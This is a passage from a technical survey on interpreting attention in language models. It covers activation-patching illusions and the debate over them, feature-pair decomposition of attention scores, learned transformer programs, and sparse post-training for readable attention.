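Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, showed that this can work through a route the model doesn't normally use. Their toy network copies a number $x$ to its output through three hidden units with the values $(x, 0, x)$. The output is twice the second unit plus the third. The first unit holds $x$, but nothing reads it. The second unit affects the output but is always zero. Only the third unit does the copying. We can patch from a run with $x = 5$ into a run with $x = 1$:

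| Patch | Hidden units | Output |
|---|---|---|
| None | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Third unit only | (1, 0, 5) | 5 |
| First unit only | (5, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Direction $(1, 1, 0)/\sqrt{2}$ | (3, 2, 1) | 5 |

The last patch gives exactly the right output without changing the third unit. It takes the first unit's difference between the runs and writes half of it to the second unit, and the output then doubles the second unit's value. Makelov and colleagues call the first unit's direction disconnected, the second's dormant, and the result an interpretability illusion.

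The same could happen in an attention head. One direction in the query might differ between questions about Ann and Bob without matching any key vector. A second direction could steer the head to the word "key" but normally be the same for both questions. Patching along the sum of the two would move the attention to "key", although the model doesn't normally find Ann's object this way. Copying the whole query avoids this problem, because the head then gets a query that the model produced itself.

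Makelov and colleagues report an example of this problem in GPT-2 on the name task. They trained a direction in a feed-forward layer that seemed to encode a name's position, although earlier work had found that this layer contributes almost nothing to the task. They don't reject the method, because they also found a direction for the same information that passed further tests of how the model uses it. They think patches to the residual stream are less prone to the problem.

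Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the word "illusion". One test for such an illusion splits a direction into a part that the next weights multiply to zero and a part that they pass on, then patches only the second part. The direction counts as illusory if most of the effect disappears. Wu and colleagues applied this test to the third unit of the toy network, which clearly does the copying. The patch raised the output from 1 to only 1.8, a fifth of the full effect, so the test wrongly classifies this unit's direction as illusory too.

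Wu and colleagues also question the evidence from GPT-2. Patches in feed-forward layers produced the predicted name in only 0.0% to 4.2% of cases, while the model normally gets 91.6% right. Makelov and colleagues had mostly measured how much a patch reduced the model's preference for the right name, which can happen without changing its answer. Wu and colleagues interpret the low success rates as a failure to find any relevant structure.

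The reply shows that this test for illusions is too strict and that the GPT-2 example is weaker than it looks. But a successful patch still isn't enough to show which route the model normally uses. In the toy network, patching along the direction that mixes the first two units works perfectly, even though it bypasses the unit that does the copying.

Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, suggest comparing every trained direction with a patch of the whole state at the same place. They prove that if a state is split into orthogonal parts, the effects of the parts approximately add up to the effect of the whole. A part can therefore have a larger effect than the whole only if the rest would push the output in the opposite direction. On film reviews, one trained direction in the final state of a small model moved the output three times as far as the whole state did, largely because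 the training objective rewarded ever larger effects. When they trained the direction to match the effect of the whole input instead, most of the excess disappeared.

Trained directions also had larger effects than the whole state at most places inside the network, mostly by changing attention. In some cases, they raised the attention to a position when patching the whole state did not. Someone who used such a direction to show that a head follows a pointer might have created the pointer by patching. Comparing a direction with the whole state doesn't reveal every problem. In the toy network, patching either the misleading direction or the whole state raises the output by 4. If the first two units were a separate component, the comparison would reveal the misleading direction, because patching that whole component would change nothing.

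### Splitting an attention score into pairs of features

Patching the query and keys shows that a match exists, but not what matches what. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, work on this at Anthropic. They first train a separate network to describe each state as a sum of features, which are directions that often have a recognisable meaning. If the features at the reading position are $x_a$ and those at the candidate position are $y_b$, the score splits into one term for each pair:

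$$s = \Big(\sum_a x_a\Big)^{\!\top} W_{QK} \Big(\sum_b y_b\Big) = \sum_{a,b} x_a^{\top} W_{QK}\, y_b .$$

$W_{QK}$ combines the query and key matrices. The full sum also includes bias terms and whatever the features fail to describe. For our prompt, with invented numbers, the result might look like this:

| Feature at the last "the" | Feature at the object | Score for "key" | Score for "map" |
|---|---|---|---|
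| The question is about Bob | Belongs to Bob | 0 | 5 |
| An object comes next | Is an object | 3 | 3 |
| Total | | 3 | 8 |

The second pair adds the same amount to both scores, so the whole gap in favor of "map" comes from the first pair. If the gap had come from a bias toward recent objects instead, the heatmap would have been the same, but the head would not have been looking up Bob.

Kamath and colleagues applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a language model. In one text, someone visits "Aunt Sally", and the model has to predict the name after a later "Aunt". The relevant heads searched for names in general and for those of aunts or uncles. When the researchers removed the aunt-or-uncle feature from the keys of 3% to 10% of the model's heads, the model stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted common names for aunts. They had to change so many heads partly because later heads seemed to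 compensate. When the researchers froze the attention of the other heads, changing less than half as many was enough.

Another example shows why the features matter. The model has to say whether a banana is yellow. One group of heads attends from the colour to "banana" when the colour fits, and another group does when it doesn't. When the researchers replaced the query-side feature for "yellow" with the one for "red", the first group stopped attending to "banana", the second group started, and the answer changed from "Yes" to "No". A bright square on "banana" in a heatmap can therefore mean either that the colour fits or that it doesn't, depending on the head.

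The method explains scores, but an attention weight also depends on the scores of all the other positions. Kamath and colleagues can list the terms for those positions too, but still have to look through them by hand. In many models, the score also depends on position information that isn't in the residual stream. Real scores also have many more terms than the table above. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) objects that this approach rarely gives simple explanations, because models spread each function over many heads.

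Other researchers look for a few directions rather than a long list of features. In *Pinpointing Attention-Causal Communication in Language Models*, Franco and Crovella (2025) search for low-dimensional features, written by earlier parts of a model, that cause a head to attend to a token. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (2026) finds directions in queries and keys that encode which items belong together. It also measures how much of the attention score these directions leave unexplained, which helps check claims about why a head attended to a particular token.

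### Training models to have readable attention

One can also build a model in which the pointer reading is more likely to be right, instead of testing a head after training. In *Learning Transformer Programs*, Friedman, Wettig and Chen (2023) trained transformers that can be converted into Python code. The residual stream consists of separate named variables. Each main attention head reads one variable as the query, one as the key and one as the value, and a learned rule determines which query value matches which key value. The head then copies the value variable from the nearest matching position. If there is no match, it attends to the first token, which works like a planned attention sink.

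These heads meet the first three conditions almost by design, because each selects one position and copies one named variable into its own separate place. A reader still has to check what the rest of the program does with the copy.

The programs got more than 99% accuracy on five of seven small tasks, such as reversing or sorting a short list. Their lowest score was 75.69%, for listing items in order of frequency. Standard transformers did better on most tasks, and the gap in accuracy reached more than 50% with longer inputs and larger vocabularies. The best program had an F1 of 76.1 for finding names of people, places and organisations in news sentences, compared with 70.5 for a small standard transformer.

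A program can be hard to understand as a whole even when each step is readable. A sorting program of about 300 lines used many separate rules of thumb. One head, for example, attended to a 1 when filling early positions and to a 4 when filling later ones.

Lee, Oozeer and Quirke (2026) tested such programs more strictly in *What Accuracy Hides In Learned Transformer Programs* and found further problems. A program for addition got 75.12% of tokens right but only 2.73% of complete answers. Training starts with soft choices and gradually sharpens them, and this can change what the model does. One partly trained addition model got 90.50% of complete answers right while its choices were still soft, but the program extracted from it got only 14.16% right, so reading the program would have given a false picture of the soft model.

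The code still helped explain errors. One program, which counts how often each number appears in a list, passed every sampled test but failed on a list of seven 4s. Its attention gave the correct count of seven, but the program output six because "seven" had never appeared as an answer in training. After Lee and colleagues added examples with larger counts and retrained the model five times, all five versions gave the right answer on each of the 335,922 possible inputs. A heatmap would not have shown the original error, because the attention was correct.

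Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training*, took existing language models and trained them further to use fewer connections. They added a gate $A_{ij}$ for each pair of positions, which is either 0 or 1, so that a head returns

$$r_i = \sum_j A_{ij}\, a_{ij}\, v_j .$$

Training closes as many gates as it can while keeping the model's prediction loss close to a target. The model doesn't rescale the remaining weights, so closing one gate leaves the other contributions unchanged. A head can also output nothing by closing all its gates, so it doesn't need an attention sink.

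| | GPT-2 | OLMo-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Connections still open | 0.22% | 0.44% |
| Loss before | 3.48 | 2.25 |
| Target loss (reached to within 0.01) | 3.50 | 2.29 |

The losses rose only a little, and OLMo-7B largely kept its performance on a set of standard tests. The attention also became much easier to trace. On a task that required copying a string of letters, 61 heads were needed to explain 90% of GPT-2's preference for the right answer before the extra training, and 9 afterwards. Across several tasks, the sparse models needed 1.4 to 4.5 times fewer heads and 5.4 to 97 times fewer connections. However, the researchers trained GPT-2 on texts of only 64 tokens and OLMo-7B on texts of 512.

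According to the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), the main limitation of this approach is that it requires further training of an existing language model. An open gate also shows only that a head can read a position. One would still have to patch the values to learn what the position stores and what the head takes from it. And because the extra training changes the model, a pointer in the sparse version may not exist in the original, so one would have to repeat the patches in the original to check.
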